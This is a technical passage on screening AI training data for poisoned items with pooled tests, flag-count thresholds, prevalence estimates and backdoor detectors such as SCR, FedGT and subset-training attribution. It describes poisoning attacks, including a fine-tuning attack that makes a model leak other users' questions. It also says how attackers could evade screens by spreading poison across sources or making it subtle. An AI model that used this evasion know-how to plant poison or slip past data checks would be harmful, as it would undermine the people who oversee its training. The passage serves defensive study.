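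Discarding a whole flagged pool may be acceptable in a huge web scrape if the bad items are weapons instructions, but it would rarely make sense for a small fine-tuning dataset that people wrote by hand. If the screener formed the pools at random, the discarded clean items are close to a random sample, so the mix of subjects hardly changes. But when each pool comes from a single source, discarding removes whole sources, and the model may lose a dialect or a subject.

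### Errors in two rounds

The screener retests only the members of flagged pools, so it finds a bad item only if the pool test flags the pool and the retest flags the item. If each test has a sensitivity of 95% and their errors are independent, the screener finds 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the bad items. Shen, Gregory and Huang (2025) note in *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data* that pooling can make estimates of prevalence more accurate, because it uses fewer tests and so has fewer chances of error. That advantage comes from the clean majority, most of which need no second test, but each bad item has more chances of being missed than under individual testing.

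Errors are seldom independent, because both tests tend to struggle with the same items. In the model by Wan and colleagues, a sample with an amount *V* of virus has a probability *t*(*V*) of testing positive alone. If it is the only positive sample in a pool of *k*, the pool tests positive with probability *t*(*V*/*k*). The two rounds together find a share of positive samples equal to the average of

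*t*(*V*/*k*) × *t*(*V*)

over all positive samples. Since both factors are low when *V* is low, this average is usually higher than the product of the two separate averages.

Suppose 90% of bad items are blatant and both tests always flag them, while the other 10% are subtle and each test has an independent 50% chance of flagging them. Each test then has a sensitivity of 95%. If an item must be flagged by both tests, they find 92.5% of bad items, compared with the estimate of about 90% from multiplying their sensitivities. If both tests missed exactly the same items, they would find 95%. The product is therefore a cautious estimate of the total. But all the missed items are subtle, and three quarters of subtle items are missed, so an attacker would try to make subtle poison.

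Shared errors make the product of the two false positive rates too low. In Liang and Zou's firearm test, the retest wrongly flagged clean images from flagged pools about five times as often as clean images in general. The same increase here would raise the number of wrongly flagged items from 484 to about 2,400 and lower the share of final flags that are correct from 65% to 27%. The screener can avoid both problems by measuring the retest's error rates on members of flagged pools. Multiplying the pooled test's sensitivity by the retest's sensitivity among the bad items in those pools gives the correct overall sensitivity, whether or not the errors are independent.

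*A robust pooled testing approach* mentions a design that repeats the pooled test to miss fewer pools. This helps when errors come from chance variation in a laboratory, but a classifier that always returns the same score for the same input would make the same mistake again. The screener could instead shuffle the items into new pools, so that each bad item has different neighbours, and retest everything flagged in either round. This doubles the number of pooled tests and nearly doubles the number of false flags, and it does little to catch items too subtle to stand out in any pool.

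### Planting known bad items

A screener can easily measure a pooled test's sensitivity beforehand by including items already known to be bad. The validation in *Efficient and effective single-step screening of individual samples for SARS-CoV-2 RNA* used three known positive samples among 64. The researchers assigned each sample to several overlapping pools of four and ran the whole arrangement with one of the positives at each of three strengths: undiluted, diluted fivefold and diluted 25-fold.

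For training data, a similar check could go as follows:

1. Collect about 300 bad items that the classifier has not trained on, from blatant to subtle, and score each one alone.
2. For every pool size under consideration, put each bad item into a pool of randomly chosen clean items, one bad item per pool.
3. Run the pooled test and record the share of these pools that it flags, separately for blatant and subtle items.
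4. Run it on at least 1,000 clean pools of each size to measure the false positive rate.
5. Retest all the planted items, including those in missed pools, to find out whether the two tests miss the same ones.
6. Repeat the check with two, four and eight bad items per pool if they are likely to come in clusters.

An observed sensitivity of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points with 300 planted items, and six points with 50. Neighbouring texts in a prompt batch can change a verdict, so each planted item should go into several different batches.

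The clean items need checking too. If the screener draws them from the unscreened dataset at a prevalence of 0.1%, about 3% of supposedly clean pools of 32 will contain a bad item. A test whose false positive rate is actually 2% would then appear to have a rate of almost 5%. The screener can find most of these bad items by retesting the flagged pools and reading what the retest flags, then leave their pools out of the count.

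## Setting a threshold on the number of flags in a pool

When a classifier takes little enough compute to score every document, a screener can use flag counts to help decide which sources to distrust. Each pool is then a natural group, such as a website, one account's uploads or the documents collected in one week. Clean sources also get some flags, so the screener has to decide how many are too many. The methods for setting this threshold come from factory inspection, epidemiology and the comparison of hospitals, and researchers have tried a few of them on labelled text.

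### How many flags a clean source gets

Suppose a source holds *n* documents, all clean, and the classifier flags each one with probability *f*, independently of the others. The number of flags then follows a binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* flags is

(*n* choose *k*) *f*ᵏ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

When flags are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs only the expected number of flags, λ = *nf*. The probability of *k* flags is then e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!.

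The screener decides how many false alarms to tolerate across all the sources and divides that by the number of sources to get the acceptable probability of a false alarm for each one. The threshold is the smallest number of flags that a clean source has at most that probability of reaching.

If a source holds 1,000 documents and the false positive rate is 1%, a clean source has 10 flags on average. Under the Poisson formula, it has a 0.35% chance of at least 20 flags and a 0.0047% chance of at least 25. Among 10,000 clean sources, a threshold of 20 gives about 35 false alarms and a threshold of 25 gives about 0.5. (The exact binomial figures are 33 and 0.4.) A screener who can tolerate ten false alarms would set the threshold at 22, which gives about seven.

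### What the threshold catches

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 80%. Each bad document then adds 0.79 flags on average, because it replaces a clean document that would have had a 1% chance of being flagged. The table gives the probability that a source of 1,000 documents reaches each threshold.

| Bad documents in the source | At least 20 flags | At least 25 flags |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
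| 5 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 31% | 3% |
| 15 | 75% | 22% |
| 20 | 97% | 63% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. Whether a threshold catches an attack of that size depends on where the attacker puts the documents. If the attacker puts 50 in each of five sources, each of those sources has about 50 flags, and a threshold of 25 is almost certain to catch all five. A reviewer then reads about 250 flagged documents, 200 of them poisoned. Without the per-source counts, those 200 would be mixed in with some 100,000 false flags from the 10,000 clean sources.

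If an attacker put one poisoned document in each of 250 sources, a threshold of 25 flags would probably catch none of those sources. A threshold of 20 would catch one or two, along with more than 30 clean sources. If the attacker instead used only 25 sources, with ten poisoned documents in each, a threshold of 25 would still catch fewer than one source on average. Flag counts can expose an abusive forum or a careless attacker, but they offer little protection against someone who controls a few dozen accounts. The assumed sensitivity of 80% is also optimistic for poison that looks like ordinary text.

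The threshold has to change with the size of the source. The thresholds in the next table give each clean source at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The last column gives the number of bad documents a source must contain for the screener to have about an even chance of catching it.

| Documents in the source | Expected flags if clean | Threshold | Bad documents for an even chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
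| 100 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 140 | 50 |

Bad documents must be more numerous to stand out in a larger source, even though they can make up a smaller share of it. Dividing a source into time windows can therefore help if the bad documents arrived together. Suppose the screener splits each of the 10,000 sources into ten windows of 100 documents. A threshold of eight flags per window gives about one false alarm across all 100,000 windows. If ten bad documents fall in the same window, the screener has an 82% chance of catching them, compared with 3% when counting flags over the whole source.

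The same calculation works with words in place of documents, as when a filter removes any page that contains several blocked terms.

### Checking a sample by hand

Acceptance sampling is an older method that factories and the US military used to judge batches of delivered goods. An inspector examines *n* randomly chosen items and rejects the batch if more than *c* of them are bad. The threshold of 25 flags works like a plan with *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 24, except that ordinary acceptance sampling assumes a human inspector who is always right, while the classifier makes mistakes.

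The probability of accepting a batch with a share *p* of bad items is the binomial probability of finding *c* or fewer bad items in a sample of *n* items. The plan's operating curve plots this probability against *p*. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calculates the curve for *n* = 52 and *c* = 3. This plan accepts 99.8% of batches with 1% bad items, 74% of those with 5% and 22% of those with 10%.

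To design a plan, the screener picks two points on the curve. The first pairs a share of bad items that is still acceptable with a limit on how often the plan may reject a batch with that share. The second pairs an unacceptable share with a limit on how often the plan may accept a batch with that share. The plan may accept or reject a batch whose share falls between the two.

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies acceptance sampling to labelled text, treating wrongly labelled items as "bad". Its strict plan should reject at most 1% of batches with 1% errors and accept at most 10% of batches with 3% errors. For a batch of 1,000, an expert checks 428 items and rejects the batch if more than eight are wrong.

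A sequential plan needs fewer checks, because the expert decides after each item whether to accept, reject or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated both kinds of plan on two datasets with known errors. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with labelled names, 6.4% of the sentences had errors. The strict sequential plan nearly always rejected the dataset and needed 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample. In the IMDB film reviews, 2.0% of labels were wrong, which lies between the plan's two limits. The verdicts were inconclusive, and the sequential plan needed 462 checks on average, compared with 682 for the fixed sample.

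These error rates are far higher than the share of bad items in most corpora. If 0.1% of a large batch is bad, a sample needs about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of containing at least one bad item. If one item in a million is bad, the sample needs about three million. Acceptance sampling is therefore useful only for sources in which bad items may be fairly common, such as a scrape of an abusive forum.

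For such sources, the screener can reject the batch if the sample contains one bad item. With a sample of 52, this rule accepts only 7% of batches with 5% bad items, while NIST's plan accepts 74%. The rule also rejects 41% of batches with 1% bad items, so it makes sense only if rejection leads to a full check of the batch.

Even when rejected batches are checked in full, a lenient plan may remove very few bad items. NIST considers batches of 10,000 items in which 3% are bad. The plan with *n* = 52 and *c* = 3 accepts 93% of these batches, and an inspector who checks the rest in full examines an average of about 750 items per batch across all batches. After the inspector replaces every bad item found, 2.8% of the items are still bad. The remaining share is highest, at 3.7%, when 6% of the items are bad at the start. It is lower for batches that start with more bad items, because the plan rejects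 more of those batches and the inspector then finds all their bad items.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A screener may also want to know how many bad documents a source contains. The flag rate *r* combines correct flags and mistakes, so *r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the sensitivity and *p* the prevalence. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimates *s* and *f* from a set of answers whose correct grades are known.

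For a source with 30 flags among 1,000 documents, the estimate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 2.5%, which is about 25 bad documents. Chance variation in the flags alone gives a 95% range of about 12 to 39. For a source of the same size with six flags, the formula gives −0.5%. The result is negative whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false positive rate, and above 100% whenever the flag rate exceeds the assumed sensitivity (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*). A slightly negative estimate is normal for a clean source, but many strongly negative estimates suggest that the assumed false positive rate is too high.

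The estimate is unstable when *s* and *f* are close, because the formula divides by their difference. If a classifier flags 30% of bad documents and 20% of clean ones, the division multiplies any error in the flag rate by ten. When *s* equals *f*, the flags contain no information about prevalence.

At low prevalence, the estimate is unstable even with a good classifier, because a small error in *f* can be larger than the prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 women known to be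 uninfected, one of whom tested positive.

The problem is worse for a corpus with 0.1% bad documents. If the screener assumes a false positive rate of 1% when it is really 1.1%, the estimated prevalence is 0.23%, more than twice the true value. A sample of 1,000 clean documents is too small to distinguish between those two rates.

Reading some of the flagged documents gives a much better estimate of the prevalence, which equals the flag rate times the share of flags that are correct, divided by the sensitivity. In this corpus, the classifier flags about 1.08% of documents. If a reviewer reads 500 randomly chosen flags and finds 37 bad documents, the estimate is 1.08% × 7.4% / 80%, or 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.016 percentage points. To get the same standard error with the correction formula, the screener would need more than 600,000 documents known to be clean. Both methods depend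 on a good estimate of the sensitivity.

Flor and colleagues used about a million simulated datasets to test ways of calculating the margin of error. The traditional intervals contained the true prevalence much less often than the stated 95%. A Bayesian interval and a newer one by Lang and Reiczigel, both of which allow for uncertainty in *s* and *f*, performed well. *Bayesian Inference of Infected Patients in Group Testing with Prevalence Estimation* (Sakata, 2020) estimates the prevalence and the error rates together from the results of overlapping pools, but assumes that every test has the same error rates.

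### Clean sources that differ from one another

False positive rates usually differ between clean sources. For example, a classifier for harmful content will flag more documents from a medical forum than from a cooking site.

Suppose half of the 10,000 clean sources have a false positive rate of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%. The average is still 1%, but a threshold of 25 now gives about 56 false alarms instead of 0.5, all from the second half. The threshold can also miss bad sources whose normal rate is low. A clean source that averages five flags reaches 17 only about once in 50,000 times, yet 17 is well below the threshold.

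The symptom is flag counts that vary more between sources than the model predicts. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so both should be about 10 in this example, but the variance is 35. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion and measure it by the ratio of actual to expected variance, which is 3.5 here.

Health researchers often meet this problem when they compare hospitals. They use funnel plots, which show each hospital's rate against its size, with limits that narrow as size grows. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals this way. Several fell outside the ordinary limits, but after a correction for overdispersion (the ratio was 4.39), only two hospitals had unusual results, one bad and one good.

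For flag counts, the screener can make a similar correction by replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, whose variance can be set separately from its mean. With a mean of 10 and a variance of 35, the threshold for about one false alarm in 10,000 sources rises from 25 to 46. The higher threshold prevents most false alarms, but a source now needs about 40 to 50 bad documents, instead of about 19, for an even chance of detection.

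It is better to find out why the sources differ. If the screener can tell the two kinds apart, separate thresholds of 16 and 32 flags also give about one false alarm in total. About 14 bad documents then give an even chance of detection in the first kind of source, and about 21 do in the second. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* similarly recommends looking first for missing variables that explain the differences, and using a statistical correction only as a last resort. Widened limits may also hide real differences. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found signs of real differences in mortality among units that were inside such limits.

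The screener can match each source with clean reference sources of the same language, subject, document length and period, and use their flag rate as *f*. The screener should check the references too, because bad documents among them would make the threshold too high. The screener should also estimate the overdispersion ratio from known clean sources, or limit the influence of the most extreme counts, so that a few very bad sources don't widen the limits enough to go undetected.

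There is good evidence that classifiers for online text need this kind of matching. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) had crowdworkers label more than 1,100 comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, then compared the labels with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Among comments that scored 0.5, those from YouTube were more likely to be toxic than those from Reddit or Twitter. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) reports a larger difference within Reddit. Comments with the same classifier score were much more likely to be political if they came from a political forum than if they came from elsewhere on the site.

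Applying the same error-rate correction to different kinds of sources can reverse a comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The graders separated right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the corrected scores favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A screener who ranks sources by corrected prevalence could make the same mistake, and should label some documents from each kind of source before comparing them.

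### Near-duplicate documents

The binomial model treats flags as independent, but web data contains many copies of the same text. If a classifier wrongly flags a news report, it will probably flag every copy too.

Suppose each source consists of 200 different texts, each present five times. A clean source still has 10 flags on average, but they come in groups of five, so five wrongly flagged texts are enough to reach 25. Among 10,000 clean sources, a threshold of 25 would give about 530 false alarms, compared with 0.5 if all 1,000 texts in each source were different.

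This problem is easy to recognise because the flagged documents in a suspicious source look alike. It can be fixed by grouping near-duplicates, counting each group once, and calculating the threshold from the number of different texts. With 200 different texts, the expected number of flags is two, and the threshold for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm is 10. When Klie and colleagues checked labelled names, they similarly counted errors by sentence because the labels within a sentence often depend on each other.

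If the screener counts copies of a text only once, the number of flags won't show when an attacker has posted the same poisoned text many times. The screener should therefore record the number of copies as a separate warning sign and remove every copy of a text that turns out to be bad.

### Changes in the classifier

A threshold also becomes wrong if the classifier changes. Wu and Resnick found that Perspective API returned much lower scores for many comments after May 2022. Toxicity estimates based on the raw scores fell suddenly on all three platforms they studied, although toxicity itself was unlikely to have dropped on all three at the same time.

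If the classifier's false positive rate and sensitivity both fall, there are fewer false alarms, so the change may look like an improvement. Suppose the false positive rate drops from 1% to 0.5% and the sensitivity from 80% to 60%. The chance of catching a source with 20 bad documents at a threshold of 25 flags then falls from 63% to about 1%. A rise is easier to notice because it produces more false alarms. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the number of false alarms among 10,000 clean sources goes from 0.5 to about 110.

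In both cases, the counts of most sources shift at the same time. To tell whether the classifier or the data has changed, the screener can keep a fixed set of clean and bad documents and rescore it regularly. If those scores change, the classifier has changed, and the screener has to calculate new thresholds and avoid comparing counts from different classifier versions. If the scores stay the same, the new documents may differ from the old ones, for example because of new slang, and the screener needs to label a fresh sample.

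### Thresholds chosen from the data being screened

It is safer to set the threshold before looking at the flag counts than to draw it above the main group afterwards. A rule such as "inspect the top 0.1%" selects ten of 10,000 sources whether none or 50 of them are bad. A screener who tries several classifiers and cut-offs and keeps the combination with the most striking outliers will also get more false alarms than the formula predicts.

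A screening rule may be overfitted to the data used to choose it if it selects far fewer suspicious sources in new data, or if reviewers find nothing wrong with most of the sources it selects. To avoid this, the screener can choose the classifier, cut-off and threshold on one random half of the sources and apply them to the other half. The split should keep each source whole and put sources that share many copied texts in the same half.

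Clean reference sources provide another check, but they can't directly confirm a very low rate of false alarms. If none of 1,000 clean sources reaches 25 flags, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30 false alarms among 10,000 sources. Lower counts are more informative. Under the Poisson model, about 83 of the 1,000 sources should have at least 15 flags, and about 14 should have at least 18. If many more sources than that reach these counts, the model is wrong and the threshold of 25 is too low.

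### Many sources and many tests

Some conventional limits are far too loose for thousands of sources. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots*, a study of prescriptions by healthcare providers, describes common limits that mark 5% or 0.2% of normal providers as unusual. Among 10,000 clean sources, these limits would mark 500 or 20 as unusually high or low.

The right threshold depends on the number of tests. A screener who checks 10,000 sources for ten kinds of harm in each of 12 months runs 1.2 million tests. If each test has an expected count of 10 flags, a threshold of 25 gives about 56 false alarms.

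The screener can instead limit the share of flagged sources that are clean. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, the standard method for this, works as follows:

1. For each source, calculate the probability that a clean source would have at least as many flags. This is its *p*-value.
2. Sort the sources from the lowest *p*-value to the highest.
3. Choose the tolerated share of false alarms *q*, such as 10%, and let *m* be the number of sources.
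4. Find the last source in the list whose *p*-value is at most *q* × (its position in the list) / *m*.
5. Flag that source and all those before it.

The threshold then depends on how many sources are clearly bad. With 10,000 sources and *q* = 10%, a lone suspicious source needs 27 flags to meet the threshold. If five others have 50 flags each, it needs only 25. If 100 sources have that many, the threshold falls to 22, and about seven of the roughly 107 flagged sources are clean. This is reasonable when a reviewer will check each flagged source, since a few false alarms among 100 correct ones waste little time.

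The procedure does not correct for copies or differences between sources. If the model used to compute the *p*-values ignores them, many clean sources will have very low *p*-values and the procedure will flag them.

### Weighing lost data against missed sources

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged source. If the screener deletes it, a threshold of 20 removes about 35,000 clean documents out of ten million, and a threshold of 25 removes about 500. If a reviewer reads only the flagged documents, false alarms at a threshold of 20 add about 700 documents to read. The chance of catching a source with 20 bad documents is 97% at a threshold of 20 and 63% at 25, so the lower threshold is clearly better when a person checks the results. Deletion would also remove a disproportionate share of clean documents on subjects such as medicine, if those documents get more flags.

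A threshold calculation can directly include the consequences of each kind of error. *On Accelerated Testing for COVID-19 Using Group Testing* (Narayanan, Heidarzadeh and Laxminarayan, 2020) shows how to decide whether a neighbourhood has a low or a high infection rate. The method combines how likely the test results are under each rate with how common each kind of neighbourhood is. In the paper's example, the low rate is 1%, the high rate is 5% and both are equally common. The method divides 64 people into four pools of 16 and classifies the rate as high if at least two pools test positive. With a perfect test, this detects 77% of high-rate neighbourhoods and misclassifies 11% of low-rate ones.

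The same reasoning works for flag counts. Suppose that in a bad source, each document has a 5% chance of being bad, so the classifier flags about 5% of its documents instead of 1%. For a source of a given size, each additional flag multiplies the odds that the source is bad by about five. If one source in 2,000 is bad and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 30 flags. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the best threshold is 27.

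The screener therefore needs only a rough estimate of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Changing that ratio a hundredfold moves this threshold by three flags, while the unequal clean rates in the earlier example moved the threshold from 25 to 46. Measuring how clean sources differ is usually a better use of time than refining the estimate of how harmful a miss would be.

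## Finding poison that shows only across many examples

A classifier that scores items one at a time can find poison only if the poisoned examples look different from clean ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack in which they look almost the same. The attacker contributes to a fine-tuning dataset that a company collects from many users, and wants the fine-tuned model to reveal the other users' questions. Each poisoned item pairs a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with an ordinary maths question. A model trained on such pairs responds to similar requests by reciting questions from its training data. With 50 poisoned items, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.8% of the other users' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison.

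The researchers tried three anomaly detectors and a language model judge to find 100 poisoned items mixed in with 5,040 clean ones. They ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, for a total of ten settings including the judge. They set the detectors to flag the most unusual 2% of items, which is roughly the true share of poison, a figure a real screener wouldn't know.

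They compared the settings by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct, *c*, with the sensitivity, *s*:

F1 = 2*cs* / (*c* + *s*).

A perfect filter scores 1, and a low value of either *c* or *s* pulls the score down. The best setting, a detector called CVDD applied to the responses, had a sensitivity of 38.8%, and 36.9% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.378. It may have done best because a poisoned response is a question where the other responses are solutions. The judge found about 4% of the poison. Five of the ten settings found none. (The paper's text says that most settings found none, but its results list five.)

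The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which may have hidden repetition that could help reveal the poison. One detector found 40% of the poisoned instructions, but only 2% of its flags were correct. With about 100 flags, that would be two instructions out of five, so the 100 poisoned items probably shared about five instructions. An instruction that appears about 20 times with a different response each time is suspicious, even if each example looks normal on its own.

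### How a group can carry a signal that its members lack

Repetition is the simplest signal of this kind, and a small shift shared by many examples is a more general one. Suppose a neural network represents each example by 1,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 among clean examples. Poisoning an example shifts its features by 2 in a direction that the screener doesn't know.

A clean example lies about 31.6 from the centre of the data, give or take 0.7. The shift increases this distance to only about 31.7, so no threshold on distance can pick out a poisoned example. Averaging 400 poisoned examples cancels most of the random variation but keeps the shift. The average lies about 2.5 from the centre, while averages of 400 clean examples lie about 1.6 from it and hardly vary.

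The average of the poisoned group also points roughly in the direction of the shift. Along the exact direction, poisoned examples would score on average two standard deviations higher than clean ones. A screener who has found a suspicious group can therefore use that average to find its suspicious members.

In practice, poisoned examples are mixed in with clean ones, so the screener has to separate them. Some poison may not shift the features at all and may show up only in the trained model's behaviour.

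### Comparing a group with clean references

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, look for shared shifts in collections of labelled photographs. They consider backdoors that make an image classifier choose one particular label, the target class, whenever a trigger appears in the picture. The screener needs a small set of images known to be clean, 30 per class by default. The method works as follows:

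1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset, including any poison, and record its features for every image.
2. For each image, find the weighted average of the clean references in its class that comes closest to its features. Subtract this average, which leaves a residual that the clean references can't explain.
3. In each class, look for a subgroup of images whose residuals share a common shift. The method does this by fitting two bell-shaped clusters to the residuals, one centred on zero and one on the shift.
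4. Compare the size of the shift across classes. A class passes this gate only if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a class from the median.
5. In the classes that pass, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift. Flag the image if its score exceeds a threshold calculated from the clean references, which with 30 references is about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean.

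The table gives averages over 12 kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other two collections.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned images flagged | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Poisoned images flagged by the best of eight other detectors | 86% | 69% | 87% |
| Poisoned images flagged if scored by the length of the residual | 70% | 16% | 25% |
| Clean images flagged | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
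| Clean images flagged without the gate | 47% | 56% | 63% |

Sensitivity was at least 98% for every attack. It fell sharply when Yang and colleagues scored images by the residual's length and ignored its direction, much as in the example with 1,000 features.

Removing the gate hardly changed sensitivity, but the method then flagged around half of all clean images. This is because even clean images have chance patterns, so step 3 finds some shift in every class. The images that determined the direction of this shift tend to score high along it. The clean references played no part in choosing the direction, so they score lower, and the threshold based on them is too low. Testing pools first saves tests in Dorfman's procedure, but here it prevents false flags. With the gate in place, the method flagged nothing in the original, unpoisoned versions of the three collections.

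The false positive rates are low across the whole collection but much higher within the attacked class. One attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned 500 of the 5,000 images in the target class. The method flagged all 500, along with about 1,200 clean images, or 2.4% of the clean images in the collection. Only the attacked class passed the gate, so the screen removed roughly 27% of that class's 4,500 clean images. This seems to have done little harm. When Yang and colleagues retrained classifiers on the remaining images, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time on average, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of classifiers trained on unpoisoned data. When the same number of images was instead removed at random from each class, the backdoors still worked 60% to 94% of the time.

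The method identifies individual images without any knowledge of the trigger or the target class. But it needs labelled classes, clean references for each class, and a classifier trained on the suspect data. It also assumes a single target class. An attacker who poisoned many classes would raise the median shift, and the gate might then let none of those classes through.

In these tests, poison made up roughly a tenth or more of the attacked class, even when it was as little as 0.1% of the whole collection. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a web corpus would be far more diluted. A text corpus also doesn't come divided into classes. Grouping documents by website or contributor might work instead, but Yang and colleagues tested only images.

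### Training models on random subsets

If a model already behaves badly, the screener can look for the training data responsible. Lin, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) by training many models on random subsets of the data and checking which examples were present when the behaviour appeared.

They measure an example's average marginal effect. Let *U*(*S*) be the strength of the behaviour in a model trained on a subset *S*, for instance the score that the model gives to the wrong label for a certain picture. The average marginal effect of example *n* is the average of

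*U*(*S* with *n* added) − *U*(*S*)

over random subsets *S* of many different sizes. Small subsets matter because a dataset usually contains more poison than an attack needs. In one experiment, removing half of the training data at random had no effect on the wrong prediction, so removing a single example from the full dataset would have shown nothing. Individual examples made a difference only in subsets of about 10% to 50% of the data.

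Measuring this separately for each of 50,000 examples would take far too many models. Lin and colleagues estimate all the effects together:

1. Draw a probability *p* at random from a short list and include each training example with probability *p*. Train a model on the result, and repeat with new draws.
2. Measure the behaviour in every model.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the strength of the behaviour from the examples each model was trained on. They use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero and so picks out a small number of influential examples.
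4. Add a decoy for each example, an imaginary item whose presence or absence is random and can't have affected any model. Keep only the examples whose coefficients are clearly larger than those that decoys get by chance.

This closely resembles group testing with overlapping pools. Each subset is a pool, each trained model is a test, and the regression decodes the results. The number of models needed also grows similarly, in proportion to *k* log₂ *N* for *k* influential examples among *N*.

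However, the constant of proportionality is large. With 50 poisoned images among 50,000, Lin and colleagues used 16 × 50 × log₂ 50,000 models, or about 12,500. They found 54% of the poisoned images, and 97% of the images they flagged were poisoned. To train more models, they fine-tuned an existing model on each subset instead of starting from scratch. With about 18,700 models, they found 87% of the poisoned images.

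Grouping the data by source reduces the number of models the search needs. In a test on Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 users into 300 groups of 1,000 by time and planted 5 poisoned sources in one group and 10 in another. To choose each training subset, they drew groups and then users within those groups. They used regression to find influential groups and then influential users inside them, with the same trained models for both steps. This identified the two groups with relatively few models. With 1,500 models, it found about 60% of the poisoned sources inside them, with almost no false flags, while a version that ignored the groups had found none.

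In their experiments the constant ranged from 8 to 48. If the same range applied to a fine-tuning dataset, finding two bad sources among 300 would take between 130 and 790 fine-tuning runs. That may be affordable for a small model, but no developer could pretrain a large model hundreds of times.

The method can identify sources or individual examples without clean references, but it needs a known behaviour to measure. This makes it better suited to investigating an incident than to screening new data. The screener can reuse the trained models for other behaviours. When Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors with 20 images each, they could trace each wrong prediction to the right backdoor, with at least 96% of flags correct.

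It also assumes that a few examples account for most of the behaviour. The 5,000 lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German probably violate this assumption, because each list contributes so little. If they all came from one account, a search by source might still find the account.

### When only group totals are visible

Sometimes privacy rules prevent the screener from looking at individual contributions. In federated learning, clients such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy and sends it to a central server, which combines the copies. A trained copy can reveal some of the data behind it, so many systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the combined model. This also hides any client that trained on poisoned data.

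*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing to this problem. It assigns the clients to overlapping groups, and the server receives one combined model for each group and tests it for signs of poisoning. To work out which clients are probably malicious, the server compares how probable the pattern of results would be if each client were malicious with how probable it would be if that client were honest. It then combines the models of the remaining clients.

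Small groups make malicious clients easier to identify but give honest ones less privacy. The server sees every client's model if each group has one client, and can't tell which clients are malicious if they are all in one group. Overlapping groups can weaken privacy further. If one group consists of clients A, B, C and D and another of A, B and C, the server can subtract the second total from the first to recover D's model. Privacy therefore depends on the smallest set of clients whose total the server can work out, which may be smaller than any of the groups.

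Xhemrishi and colleagues tested the method on three image collections with 15 clients, some of which had deliberately mislabelled their training pictures. Removing the clients it identified made the attack much less successful than with no defence. On two of the collections, the method also clearly outperformed an existing defence that limits the influence of unusual models without identifying any clients.

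The server needs a test for poisoned group models and an estimate of how many clients are malicious. It doesn't need access to the training data, but the method identifies only which clients to exclude, not which of their examples are bad. The method is designed for up to about 100 clients, so it can't replace a search through millions of documents. It might suit a developer who gets data from a few dozen suppliers, although that developer can usually inspect the data directly.

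### Measuring a dataset's shift towards unwanted traits

Before a model trains on a dataset, when there is no bad behaviour to trace yet, a screener can check whether the data resembles text that goes with an unwanted trait. Chen and colleagues proposed doing this with persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty. The screener runs the dataset through the model and measures how far, on average, the activations extend along each vector. The dataset is suspicious if they extend further than they do for a comparable clean dataset.

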